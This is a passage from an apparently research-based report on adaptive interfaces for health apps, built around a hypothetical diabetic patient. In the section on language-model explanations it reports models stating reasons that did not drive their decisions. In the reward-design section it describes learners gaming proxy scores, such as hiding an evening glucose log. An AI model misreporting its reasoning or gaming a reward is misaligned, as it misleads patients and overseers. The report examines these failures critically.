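*Highlighting* leaves everything in place, but it can be distracting. In the 2006 study, buttons turned magenta, and people found that the distraction outweighed the benefit. When Findlater and colleagues later tested highlighting in menus, people liked it but were no faster than with a plain menu, even when the system was right 79% of the time. Those menus had only 16 items, arranged in related groups. Highlighting probably helps more in long, disordered lists, such as the 50 randomly ordered countries in Tsandilas and schraefel's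 experiment.

*Fading in* also leaves everything in place. In the menus that Findlater and colleagues designed, three predicted items appear immediately and the other 13 fade in over half a second. The technique relies on the finding that a sudden appearance draws the eye automatically, whereas a colour usually does so only if the person is looking for it. People can still ignore the early items if they know where to go.

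In two experiments with a total of 48 people, fading menus were faster than plain ones when predictions were 79% accurate, and not significantly slower when they were 50% accurate. They were also faster than menus with highlighting. But the effect is sensitive to timing. In an early version, the remaining items appeared suddenly after a delay of up to a tenth of a second, and three of the four people who tried it preferred an ordinary menu. All 24 participants in the first experiment were between 19 and 45. Half a second of pale grey text could be an obstacle for Ruth, so a designer would have to test the effect again with people who have poor sight. The fade also should not delay a warning or an emergency button.

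### Where, how often and how much

Elective changes, which the user can ignore, look safer than mandatory ones, but the evidence is less direct than reviews suggest. Findlater and Gajos cite the 2006 study as showing that the elective design, which copies items, was faster than the mandatory one, which moves them, but the study found no significant difference between the two. The better argument for elective changes is that users can still reach an item the old way when the system guesses wrong, so its guesses can be less accurate and still meet the break-even rule.

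A shortcut also has to be where the user will notice it. In the 2008 experiment, the extra toolbar was so far from the ordinary buttons that people had to shift their gaze to check it, and ten of the 23 participants wished it were closer. At 50% accuracy, they missed or ignored 29% of the useful copies. Comments in the 2006 study suggest that distance matters most in quick, repetitive work. People doing longer tasks cared less about it and liked having related functions together. Ruth's morning tap is quick and habitual, so a row of shortcuts should be directly above her tiles, not in a corner or a side menu. Gajos and colleagues suggested placing the copies closer to the ordinary buttons but did not test it.

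Split menus that changed once and those that changed after every selection gave conflicting results, which suggests that how often the screen changes also matters. Gajos and colleagues suspect that frequent changes are harmful mainly because they make a screen harder to predict. If the rule behind the changes is less obvious than a list of recent items, a designer can save up changes and make them at a moment the patient will remember, such as after a clinic visit. For example, the screen could change four times a year while the model keeps learning every day.

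None of these experiments compared small changes with large ones. The researchers kept changes small, and the toolbar in the 2008 experiment replaced at most one button after each click. Patients have also said they prefer small, infrequent changes. Small changes make mistakes easier to trace, too. If Ruth stops logging her glucose after one tile has moved, the cause is fairly clear, but after a full redesign it could be any of the changes.

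### What people stop noticing

A screen that always offers the right function gives people little reason to look at the rest. Findlater and McGrenere (2007), in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, argued that the usual performance measures do not capture this effect. Researchers can measure awareness with a recognition test, in which people who have used an interface say which functions they remember seeing. They can also time people on a new task that requires a function they have not yet used.

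The later menu experiments showed that people do worse on both measures when adaptive menus are highly accurate, so improving the algorithm can make this problem worse. The problem also occurs when users make the changes themselves. Findlater first noticed the trade-off in interviews with long-term users of personalised software (*Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces*, 2009). Giving Ruth full control over her layout would not by itself stop her from forgetting what she has put away.

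Findlater and Gajos suggest that awareness matters most in software whose users are expected to become experts, and that efficiency may matter more in software used only occasionally. Most health apps would fall into the occasional group, but some of their functions are meant for events that have not happened yet. Suppose Ruth's app has a symptom log that she has never opened because she has had no symptoms. A model trained on her taps moves it behind "More". Six months later her feet begin to feel numb, which can be a sign of nerve damage from diabetes. She doesn't search for the log because she no longer knows the app has one. The numbness goes unrecorded unless she remembers to mention it at her next appointment.

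Hiding a warning is worse than hiding a log, because people may search for a log they need but won't search for a warning they don't expect. A screen that hides a warning also looks the same as a screen with nothing to warn about. Frequency of use is a bad way to decide whether to hide a warning, since a patient who has dismissed it ten times may still need it the eleventh time.

Keeping such functions in a fixed, visible place helps, but people can overlook things that never move. A designer could also have patients use the symptom log before they need it, for instance by recording "no symptoms" once a month. After a few weeks, the designer can check patients' awareness by showing them a list of functions and asking which ones the app has. The list should include some functions the app lacks, because otherwise a patient who ticks everything would get a perfect score.

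### Highlighting data in intensive care

A patient in intensive care generates far more data than a doctor can read, and the few values that matter today may be on different screens. *Using machine learning to selectively highlight patient information* (King, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype, the Learning Electronic Medical Record, that uses doctors' past choices to predict which data they will want to see.

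Eleven critical care physicians provided the training data by reviewing 178 past cases of acute kidney or respiratory failure and ticking the items they would need to present each patient at morning rounds. The researchers then built a separate model for each type of item, such as glucose levels. They had enough data for 80 models and kept the 25 that performed best.

Twelve physicians tested these models on 18 new patients. They reviewed some patients on the ordinary display, some on the same display with orange boxes around the predicted items, and some on a display showing only the predicted items. Together, they completed 72 case reviews with each version.

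Physicians considered 52% of the highlighted items relevant, compared with 15% expected from random highlighting. The system found 77% of the relevant items among the 25 types it had models for, but only 43% of all relevant items. The gap matters because a missing box could mean either that the system classified the item as irrelevant or that it had no model for it. The researchers built a model only for types of item that were available in at least 20 training cases and that physicians had chosen in at least five. Rare items, which a tired doctor may be most likely to forget, could therefore never get a box.

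| Display | Average preparation time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 140.4 s |
| All data, with highlights | 146.4 s |
| Highlighted data only | 114.9 s |

Highlighting alone saved no time. Hiding the other data saved about 25 seconds compared with the ordinary display, but the difference was significant only at the lenient 10% level King and colleagues chose.

After presenting a case from the reduced display, the physicians saw the hidden data and could revise their presentation. They revised nothing in 33 of the 72 reviews. In 26, they made revisions that they rated as having no or minor impact on the patient's care. In the other 13 (18%), they judged that the revision would have had a major impact. The 18% is a share of the case reviews, although King and colleagues at one point describe it as a share of the hidden data items.

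Across 72 reviews, the reduced display saved about half an hour in total, with one major revision for every two and a half minutes saved. That would be a very poor trade-off, although it may look worse in this experiment than it really is. The physicians rated their own revisions, and those who had used the ordinary display didn't get a second look, when some of them might also have found something important to add.

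King and colleagues used the reduced display only as an experiment and expect clinicians to keep access to all the data in a working system. The safer display, which draws boxes around some of the data, carries a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's cues instead of one's own search. A doctor who has learned to trust the boxes may skim over the rest. The researchers raised this possibility but did not measure it, because physicians who used that display had no revision stage. The study's figure for missed data therefore applies only to the reduced display, which hid some of the data.

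Before buying a highlighting system, a hospital should ask how often physicians miss a decisive item that the system hasn't highlighted. The vendor could test this by giving physicians cases in which the decisive item has no highlight, and comparing how often they miss it with and without highlights elsewhere on the screen. The test is more important for a system that is usually right, because its users have more reason to trust it.

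The models also depend on context. *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, from the same project, defines context as the combination of the user, the task and the patient's case. By this definition, two doctors could see different highlights for the same patient, and the same doctor could see different highlights when preparing for rounds than when prescribing. That may make the highlights more relevant, but also harder to predict. A label such as "Highlighted for morning rounds" would at least show the doctor which task the highlights were chosen for.

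Improving a fixed display can also reduce doctors' mental effort. Pollack and Pratt's *Association of Health Record Visualizations With Physicians’ Cognitive Load* (2020), a study of 29 physicians, linked displays that highlighted clinically meaningful patterns to a lower workload than displays where physicians had to search for them. In *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload* (2019), Mazur, Mosaly and colleagues also found a lower workload among physicians who used an improved version of a record system. Neither improvement involved a model that learned from its users. A hospital should therefore compare a learning display with a well-designed fixed one, not just with its current cluttered screen.

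### Redesigning a medication screen

Suppose Ruth's app has a medication screen with four cards, one for each dose of the day. She takes a blood-pressure tablet before breakfast, metformin for her diabetes with breakfast and again with dinner, and a statin at bedtime. Each card has a "Taken" button. The screen also has a box for warnings and a link for reporting side effects, both below the cards. The text is too small for her, and in the evening she has to scroll to reach the last card.

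A designer decides to fix this with a model trained on Ruth's taps. Whenever she opens the screen, the card the model predicts she is most likely to tap moves to the top and grows, and the other three shrink. The side-effects link goes behind "More" because she has never used it. Any warning she has closed three times collapses.

The model is right 90% of the time, so Ruth soon learns to tap the top card without reading it. One morning she has just swallowed her blood-pressure tablet, but the top card is for metformin. She taps "Taken". The app records a metformin dose she hasn't taken and reminds her to take the blood-pressure tablet she has already swallowed. She may skip the metformin and take the blood-pressure tablet twice. A less accurate model would have annoyed her more, but she would have kept reading the cards. A few weeks later, her doctor raises the dose of the blood-pressure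 tablet and she begins to feel dizzy. The app has collapsed the warning about dizziness, and she doesn't know that she can report the symptom there.

A better redesign keeps the four cards in the order of the day. A strip directly above them repeats the next dose due, with the medicine's name and time in large type. What the strip shows depends on the prescription schedule and not on Ruth's taps, so she can always work out what it will show. When nothing is due, it gives the time of the next dose and stays the same height, so the cards below never shift. In the evening, Ruth can see the next dose without scrolling.

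Copying a card leaves two "Taken" buttons for the same dose. Tapping either one must mark both at once, or Ruth might think she still has a tablet to take.

After Ruth agrees, the app enlarges the text once, by the same amount on every card. The designer puts the warnings and the side-effects link above the cards so that the larger cards can't push them out of sight, and both stay there however rarely she uses them. When her doctor changes a prescription, the app highlights the affected card until she opens it. The highlight colour is used for nothing else, so she can learn what it means.

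The schedule may predict Ruth's taps less accurately than the trained model, for example if she always takes her statin an hour late. But the correct suggestion on this screen is the dose her doctor prescribed, whatever she usually taps. The strip could still make her less aware of the rest of the screen. After she has used it for a month, the designer should ask her to report a made-up side effect and see whether she can find the link.

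## Explaining changes and letting users reverse them

A simple rule helps Ruth only if she notices that the screen has changed and can connect the change to the rule. She also needs a way to undo the change if the app gets it wrong. But explanations take time to read, and some are false.

### Four things to tell the user

Suppose Ruth's app has a glucose chart at the bottom of the home page. She keeps scrolling down to it, so one night the app moves it to just below the tiles. The glucose log, which is separate, stays where it is. The table shows how the app could explain the move.

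| What Ruth may need to know | Wording |
|---|---|
| That something changed | "Your glucose chart has moved. It is now just below your tiles." |
| Why | "You opened it on 21 of the last 30 days. The app moves a chart up once you open it on 20." |
| From what data | "The app counted which charts you opened from June 1 to June 30. It did not use your glucose readings." |
| How to change it back | "Move it back and keep it there." |

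The app should put the notice and an undo button where the chart used to be, because Ruth will look there first. The reason and the data can go behind a link such as "Why did this move?" A message that vanishes after five seconds doesn't help someone who notices the change three days later, so the app also needs a list of recent changes.

Vague wording often explains only part of a change. Ruth can see from a "Personalized for you" badge that something is different, but not what. "Based on your activity" could refer to her taps or to her blood sugar. The difference matters because a patient might interpret a glucose chart moving up the page as a warning.

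### What explanations cost

People seldom want an explanation of a minor automatic decision. In *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) interviewed 21 people about everyday systems that adapt to their users. The interviewees usually felt that explanations weren't worth the effort of reading. In a two-week diary study, 14 people wanted an explanation in 7% of entries. At that rate, an app that explained every decision would show about 13 unwanted explanations for each wanted one.

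Errors in these systems had minor consequences, whereas a patient whose glucose log has disappeared may badly want an explanation. The 7% figure is therefore a reason to keep explanations short and optional, not to omit them.

Explanations can also make a system easier to use without teaching people how it works. In *Usability Trade-offs for Adaptive User Interfaces*, Paymans, Lindenberg and Neerincx (2004) gave 17 students a mobile video player that switched its sound, picture, subtitles, touch input and speech input on or off to suit the surroundings. One group had a row of icons showing which of these were on, and could open a second row showing why the others were off. Each student watched a half-hour video in a laboratory furnished as a living room and another at a bus stop.

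The students took a test before and after, choosing which of five combinations the player would use in each of ten situations. The average score fell from 5.38 to 3.50 in the group with icons and from 4.67 to 4.22 in the other group. Yet the students with icons understood the player significantly better during the first video. Paymans and colleagues also report that these students trusted it significantly more, but the printed significance value is 0.36, which would support this only if it is a misprint for 0.036.

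Perhaps the students with icons could see what the player was doing and so had less reason to work out its rules. The icons may not have harmed learning, because with so few people the final gap of 0.72 points could easily be chance. A designer can check for the same problem by asking patients to predict a change: "You open your sleep chart on 25 days this month. What will happen to it?"

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, studied how much an explanation should contain. They distinguished soundness (everything in the explanation is true of the system) from completeness (the explanation covers the whole system). They gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The recommender chose songs using 100 decision trees (branching sets of rules). The soundest explanations described these trees, while the least sound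 replaced them with one rule about a single feature, such as loudness.

| Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Very sound and very complete | Three of the four best scores for understanding, and high trust |
| Moderately sound and complete | Most scores near the bottom |
| Very sound but incomplete | Poor understanding, and little benefit for the effort |
| Complete but oversimplified | Second-best average understanding, the best balance of benefit and effort, and the least trust |

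The researchers had expected the moderate version to work best. Only about four people saw each version, so the ranking could change in a larger study. The sessions also lasted up to two hours, far longer than Ruth would spend on a chart. But the participants' comments show how oversimplifying can backfire. One participant who kept seeing loudness given as the reason said, "I'm really not understanding why it keeps going back to that".

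At some point, every participant also assumed the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of what it used. Ruth's explanation therefore states that the app did not use her glucose readings.

A designer who uses a simple rule doesn't have to choose between a sound explanation and a complete one. Two sentences can explain Ruth's chart accurately and in full, whereas a designer who uses 100 decision trees has to leave something out or distort it. Kulesza and colleagues also cite Bunt and colleagues, who found that people had very little interest in explanations when they couldn't directly control the system's reasoning. An explanation is more useful next to a button that lets the reader act on it.

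### When a language model writes the reason

A language model can turn a record of a change into a friendly sentence. In some systems, such as Santilli and colleagues' dashboard with its explanation panel, the model also selects the change and then generates an explanation for it. That explanation can be wrong even when it is fluent.

One likely cause, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), is that a model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without information about how it reached that answer. If Ruth asks why her chart moved, the model may therefore give a good reason for moving a chart, whether or not that reason influenced the move.

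Experiments with medical questions suggest that this happens often. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) removed the concepts that models had cited and checked whether the answers changed. Only 19% of the cited symptoms and 32% of the cited anatomical terms had driven the answer. Models can also misreport the text they are given. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models why they had rejected an option. In a pilot, the models named something as missing that was in the text in about 32% of their specific reasons.

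Such explanations can still help predict how a model will answer similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, including some about patients with possible heart disease or diabetes. Other models tried to predict each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the errors predictors made without them. However, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong.

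The safest arrangement is to let a fixed rule make the decision and use the language model only to word the explanation. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (Klymenko, 2026) tested this on simulated industrial sensor readings. Detectors identified why a reading had changed, and a language model explained the cause. Software then checked, among other things, that the explanation gave the same cause as the detectors and used only numbers found in the evidence. If an explanation failed, the operator got a standard text instead.

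Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed. Klymenko rated 50 of those and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. When the language models had to find the cause themselves from the same evidence, the best was right in 59% of cases and the detectors in 90%.

The errors that passed would also be easy to make in a health app. Two explanations gave the 40 seconds between an alarm and a decision as the length of a fault. A model might likewise tell Ruth that she opened her chart 30 times, when 30 is the number of days the app examined. Checking only that the number is in the log would miss this, so the software should insert each number in its proper place. The models also explained the detectors' wrong decisions as if they were right, so an explanation that matches the log can still describe a bad change.

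So that the developer can check an explanation, the app should record the old and new layouts, the version of the rule or model, the data it used and the exact words Ruth saw. If a fixed rule moved the chart, the developer can compare the explanation with this record. If a language model made the decision, the record shows what information the model had, but not which part affected the decision. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that checking what an explanation states cannot show why the model stated it.

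The developer then has to rerun the decision with some of the data removed. Suppose the model's explanation is that it moved the chart because Ruth opens it often. With her full record, the model moves the chart in 18 of 20 runs. It still does so in 17 without the data on how often she opens the chart, but in only 3 without the data on her zooming. Zooming was probably the main cause, and the explanation was wrong. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a similar test, which changes part of the input and, if the decision changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the change to the input.

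This test can miss a cause if either of two facts would have been enough on its own, so the developer should also try removing both together. Routine changes such as moving a chart need none of this effort, because a standard sentence with the right numbers filled in will do.

### Undoing, pinning and starting again

Users need different controls depending on whether they object to one change, to the timing of changes, or to what the app has inferred about them.

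| Control | On the screen | In the user model |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | One change goes back | The app records the refusal |
| Pin | One item stays put | Learning continues, but cannot move the item |
| Pause | No automatic layout changes until the user resumes | The user chooses whether learning continues |
| Edit an inferred trait | The app offers to reverse changes that relied on it | The user's correction replaces the guess |
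| Reset the user model | The layout stays as it is | The app deletes what it inferred, but keeps health records |
| Return to the standard layout | Items go back to their original places | The model stays, but automatic changes pause |

*Undo* should reverse only the change the user selects. If the app enlarged Ruth's text on Monday and moved her chart on Wednesday, she should be able to restore the old text size on Friday without moving the chart back or losing any readings. The app also has to record the reversal in its user model. Otherwise, if Ruth undoes the chart move, the app will find the same 21 days in its records the next night and move the chart again.

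*Pinning* protects an item before the app makes any changes. Ruth can pin her step count and let the app rearrange the rest. The clinic's pin on the glucose log should also be visible, with a note that her nurse asked for it, so that Ruth doesn't think the app is broken when she can't move the log.

If Ruth *pauses* layout changes for three months while the model keeps learning, it may have a dozen changes ready on the day she resumes. The app should offer them one at a time. It should also make clear that pausing layout changes does not switch off medication reminders or glucose alarms.

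If users can edit a trait the app has inferred, the app should describe it in terms they can judge. "Possible tremor" is close to a diagnosis and may frighten Ruth. "Needs larger buttons" describes what the app will do, and she can easily tell whether it is right. If she changes it to "no", the app should not infer it again from the same typing errors. Her diagnoses belong in the clinical record, where corrections need a clinician.

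*Resetting the model* makes sense when old habits no longer apply, for example after Ruth switches from tablets to insulin. It is a poor substitute for undo, because someone annoyed by one misplaced item would lose everything else the app has learned.

Returning to the standard layout helps when Ruth is lost, or when her nurse is on the phone telling her where to tap. The button that does this must never move. The app should keep her larger text when the layout resets, because otherwise she might not be able to read the screen well enough to make the text larger again.

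Researchers have seldom tested these controls separately, so designers have little evidence about which ones to make prominent. Undo and pin probably belong beside the item, since Ruth will want them while looking at it. The others, except the button for the standard layout, can go in the settings.

### A layer for changing the rules

These controls let Ruth correct the app's decisions, but not the rule that produced them. *Supporting User Control of User Interface Adaptation with an Extra-UI* (Sharaoui, 2026) develops the separate control layer mentioned earlier so that users can inspect and change the adaptation rules while the system is running. An ordinary setting would let Ruth put her chart at the top, while in a control layer she could find the rule "Move a chart up after I open it on 20 of 30 days" and raise 20 to 25.

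Sharaoui built two prototypes. One lets people change which hand gestures trigger which commands. The other is a data dashboard for murder investigations that lets investigators adjust the threshold at which a machine-learning model highlights something. Exploratory studies with 12 and 64 people suggested that the prototypes improved control and understanding, but Sharaoui gives no scores, and neither prototype was designed for patients.

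A health app would need limits on what users can change. If a user set the threshold for automatic changes to two days, their charts might move every week. The app could show what each new setting would have done over the past month before the user accepts it. Users should be able to see but not change the rules set by their clinic, and the app should name someone they can ask about them.

### Controls that do nothing

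In *The illusion of control* (2018), people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the results disappointed them, they often blamed themselves.

A larger experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, while others had an identical slider that only shuffled them. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1 point for the fake slider in the earlier research.

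Only 64 of the 226 people with the fake slider used it. Using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Hsu and colleagues suggest the earlier effect may have been larger because that feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a fake slider gave people more to look at. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, which reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, also found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a good result unless it improved their chances.

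A small gain in satisfaction would be a poor reason to deceive patients. Once they find out, they may lose trust in the whole app, including its accurate warnings. Fake controls also hide faults. If Ruth thinks she has paused the app and her chart moves anyway, she may assume she pressed the wrong button and never report the problem.

Designers can accidentally create controls that don't do what they appear to do. An update may ignore pins that users set earlier, or "Pause" may stop the notices but not the changes. Users also can't easily check a control that takes effect later, so the app should confirm what will happen and when: "No charts will move until you turn this back on."

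### Trust that matches reliability

Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a system where it is reliable and not elsewhere. For instance, Ruth should trust the app less once an explanation shows that it moved a chart because of a week when her grandson was playing with her phone.

Most studies measure how much people trust a system without testing whether that trust is warranted. Kaars Sijpesteijn (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Explainable Interfaces for Agentic Health Assistants*, showed 11 people three mock-ups of an AI health assistant giving advice about a mild fever. One had only a short text with next steps, another added a few simple graphics, and the most detailed let people explore their medical history and a network of related data.

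Eight of the 11 participants preferred the version with simple graphics for real use, but six chose the most detailed version as the most trustworthy. The group rated that version's clarity at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 4.27 for the short text, so it may have looked expert partly because it was hard to follow. People with lower health literacy tended to find the plain text clearer than the simple graphics, though the difference could be due to chance in so small a group.

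Kaars Sijpesteijn recommends showing the advice and next steps first, then a brief reason, with sources and detailed evidence available on request. This order also makes sense for Ruth's chart. But all three mock-ups gave the same advice, so the study could not show whether any of them helped people tell good advice from bad.

A designer has to include some harmful changes in a test to find out whether explanations help patients tell them from helpful ones. Suppose that patients judge 40 proposed changes, of which 30 are helpful and 10 are harmful. Without explanations, they accept 28 of the helpful changes and 8 of the harmful ones. With explanations, they accept 24 and 2. The number of correct decisions, counting both helpful changes accepted and harmful ones rejected, rises from 30 to 32, and patients accept six fewer harmful changes. Overall acceptance falls from 90% to 65%, which a vendor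 might report as a loss of trust.

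## Building the part of the system that learns

Explanations and undo buttons deal with a change after the app has made it. How often people need them depends on how the app chooses its changes. A designer can write rules by hand, have software predict a user's habits or learn from rewards, or ask a language model to lay out the screen.

### Four ways to choose a change

A fixed rule, such as moving a chart up once Ruth has opened it on 20 of 30 days, needs no training data, and she can learn it from one sentence. But as Todi, Bailly and colleagues point out in *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the designer has to write rules for every situation the system may meet and settle conflicts when several apply. If one rule enlarges Ruth's text and another keeps the emergency contact on the first screen, a third has to set which takes priority when a small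 phone can't fit both.

Habit prediction relies on a record of one person's behaviour. The simplest methods track how often or how recently the person used each function, and ignore the order of actions. Petit and Chêne (2025), in *Robust and continuous machine learning of usage habits to adapt digital interfaces*, describe an algorithm that learns sequences of actions, along with circumstances such as day and place. If Ruth usually checks her steps and then her sleep on Sunday evenings, the algorithm could offer the sleep chart as soon as she opens the step count. It also produces a map of her usual routes through the app, which a developer can read. Petit and Chêne tested the algorithm only on simulated users of a menu.

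Their algorithm uses Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior estimate and revise it as evidence comes in, so a few observations don't lead to a firm conclusion. Suppose Ruth has opened her step count first on all three mornings so far. A plain count puts the chance of her doing so tomorrow at 100%. A simple Bayesian rule adds one imaginary morning on which she did and one on which she didn't, which gives 4/5, or 80%. After 30 mornings out of 30, it gives 31/32, or 97%. Assuming that she wants whatever she taps first at the top, the values used earlier for her layout mean that the app should ask her at 80% and act at 97%.

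Reinforcement learning searches for the changes that score highest, so someone has to define the score. A language model can start with no history because it already contains general knowledge about screens and health.

| Method | What it needs | How predictable it is | Where the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A designer who foresees the situations | High if the rule is short and visible | Change the threshold or turn the rule off |
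| Habit prediction | A record of one person's actions | Moderate; it follows her routine | Correct or delete a habit |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward, and either many trials or a simulated user | Low, because a change may pay off only several steps later | Rate examples or reject an update |
| Language model | A prompt and a list of what the screen can show | Low; the same prompt can produce different layouts | State a wish in plain words, though the model may not follow it |

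One app can use several methods. Ruth's could use a fixed rule for the emergency page and habit prediction for a row of shortcuts.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning for a screen has three basic parts:

- *State*: the current layout, plus what the system has estimated about the user.
- *Action*: a change the system may make, which can include making none.
- *Reward*: a score for the result.

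The software looks for the actions that bring the highest total reward over time. It usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor once for every step into the future. Suppose moving a tile confuses Ruth for 5 seconds this week and saves her 1 second in every later week. With a factor of 0.9, the savings add up to 9 seconds (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on), so the move has a net gain of 4 seconds. With a factor of 0.5, the savings add up to only 1 second, so the move has a net loss of 4 seconds. A designer who picks this factor is deciding how much inconvenience a patient should put up with now for later benefits.

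Todi and colleagues built a planner for menus of up to 20 items. Its state combined the menu's order and grouping with estimates of which items the user wanted and how well the user remembered their positions. The planner could move or swap items and groups, add or remove a dividing line, or leave the menu unchanged.

The planner was trained on simulated users because learning by trial and error with real people would have meant giving them many bad menus. Some simulated users read down the list, some looked for the right group first, and some went straight to where they remembered the item. If an item was not where they expected, the simulation added a penalty for surprise and slowed their search. The reward was the selection time that a change saved. The planner explored sequences of changes several steps ahead and then made the first change in the best one.

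The planner could also judge a change by its worst result instead of its average. Suppose moving an item makes people who read down the list 0.3 seconds faster but people who rely on memory 0.2 seconds slower. The average across the two groups is a gain of 0.05 seconds, but a conservative planner would reject the move because it slows the second group.

In an experiment with 18 people aged 18 to 38, selections took an average of 2.16 seconds with the planner, 2.28 with a static menu and 2.30 with a menu that reordered items by frequency of use. Fifteen people noticed changes in the frequency menu, but only two worked out what caused them. The planner's advantage over the static menu was statistically significant, but the static menu listed its items in random order, and people complained about the grouping. A static menu with sensible groups might have done as well.

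The planner also depended on good models of how people search menus, which psychologists have studied for decades. Nobody has a comparable model of how Ruth will react to a week of high readings.

### Letting users train the learner

Users can supply part of the reward. Gaspar-Figueiredo, Abrahão and Fernández-Diego (2025), in *Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces*, asked 33 computer science students to compare pairs of four-second clips of interfaces adapting. The researchers then trained a separate learner for each student, using a reward that combined that student's choices with a general model of engagement.

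The students later used a course catalogue and a trip planner, one adaptive and the other fixed. They rated their satisfaction at 6.90 out of 10 with the adaptive version and 5.93 with the fixed one. Engagement was 3.41 and 3.18 out of 5, respectively. An earlier study, which trained the learner for everyone on one experimenter's preferences, had found no significant improvement.

However, training the system for each person takes work. The students made 8,356 comparisons, or about 253 each. Ruth would need at least 17 minutes to watch that many pairs of clips, even with both clips in a pair playing at once. By then a designer would know which text size and layout she liked best and could set them directly. Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues did not compare their learner with a fixed interface set to each student's preferences, so the benefit may have come from knowing the preferences rather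 than from continued adaptation.

Feedback can also make a learning system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct a software agent's moves in a simple grid game and analysed results from 280 participants. In the group whose agent updated automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent's play on the board the person had corrected, but only 65% improved it across a range of boards.

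Other participants could reject an update after seeing the old and new versions side by side. They made the right choice for 42% of the harmful updates when they saw both versions on the board they had corrected, and for 73% when they saw them on a board where the two differed most. So if Ruth complains about her morning screen, the app should preview its update on the screen that would change most, perhaps the evening one, and let her keep the old version.

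### When a higher score is worse for health

*Intelligent Front-End Personalization* (2026) lists the signals that learning interfaces typically respond to: how long people look at something, how often they click, and how fast they finish a task. These are easy to record, but any of them can mislead a health app. Ruth spends more time in the app when she can't find her glucose log, and she finishes a task faster if the app hides a warning she would have stopped to read.

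Suppose Ruth makes 20 taps a week and records six readings when the log is at the top of the page. When a step-count competition is at the top, she makes 45 taps and records three readings. A learner rewarded for taps will put the competition at the top. Better software would only reach the same layout sooner, because the designer chose to reward taps.

Even a reward that sounds medical can rise without any improvement in health. A patient might log her glucose before breakfast and after dinner in an app that rewards its learner for the share of readings in the target range. In one week, 10 of her 14 readings are in range (71%). The learner then makes the log harder to find in the evening, when her glucose is usually high. The next week she logs only seven readings, and six are in range (86%), so the score goes up although her glucose hasn't improved.

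One remedy is to measure the result independently of what people do on the screen. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well. Each of the 79 trial participants had an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the learning algorithm decided whether to send a prompt, and its reward depended on how well the person brushed, whether or not they opened the app.

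Prompts can lose their effect if people get too many. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) therefore includes a penalty in the Oralytics reward for the delayed harm of sending messages. An algorithm that learns which layout to use could have a similar penalty for each change, to account for the relearning it requires of users.

Each person in the trial provided only 140 decisions, too few to learn from separately, so Oralytics used one model for everybody. This speeds up learning, but the model learns what works for the average participant. The same approach would suit Ruth's layout only as far as she resembles other patients. The trial does not show that the learner improves dental health; Trella and colleagues planned a randomised trial to begin in spring 2025.

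### Engagement in a diabetes-prevention app

Sweetch, an app for people at risk of type 2 diabetes, uses reinforcement learning to personalise its push notifications. It draws on data such as weight, meals, location, movement and calendar entries, and the algorithm receives rewards or penalties depending on what the user does. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 151 people who had used the app in a year-long trial.

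The researchers measured engagement by how many days out of 330 a person opened the app. The median was 98. The trial's main target was a specified improvement in weight, blood sugar, or weight and exercise together. The odds of reaching it were 2.6 times as high for the third of users who opened the app most as for the third who opened it least. The 95% confidence interval is 1.1 to 6.0, so the true difference could be tiny or very large. The middle third did not do significantly better than the lowest.

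Lalani and colleagues warn that the link between opening the app and losing weight may not be causal. Motivated people may both open the app more and lose more weight, and people who are losing weight may open it to admire their progress. The link is therefore not enough to conclude that the learner should get people to open the app more often.

Counting openings also misses some of the app's possible benefits. If a notification persuades Ruth to go for a walk and she leaves without opening the app, a learner rewarded for openings gets no reward. It does get one if a notification makes her curious enough about a leaderboard to open the app, even if she stays on the sofa.

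After a year, 128 of the users rated the features. Half agreed that the digital scale had helped them reach their goals, and 47% agreed that weight tracking had. Only 29% agreed that the notifications, the feature that learns, had helped, while 31% disagreed. People may not notice what influences them, but these ratings give a buyer little reason to pay extra for notifications that learn.

The full trial compared Sweetch with a program led by human coaches. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that 64% of the app group completed their program, compared with 50% of the coached group. However, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports that almost the same share of each group met the main target, 31.7% with the app and 31.9% with coaches. The higher completion rate may not mean much, since an app program may take less effort to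 complete than a course of coaching. The similar success rates are encouraging for people who can't get a coach, but they don't show whether the learning component helped, because no group used Sweetch without it.

### A dashboard laid out by a language model

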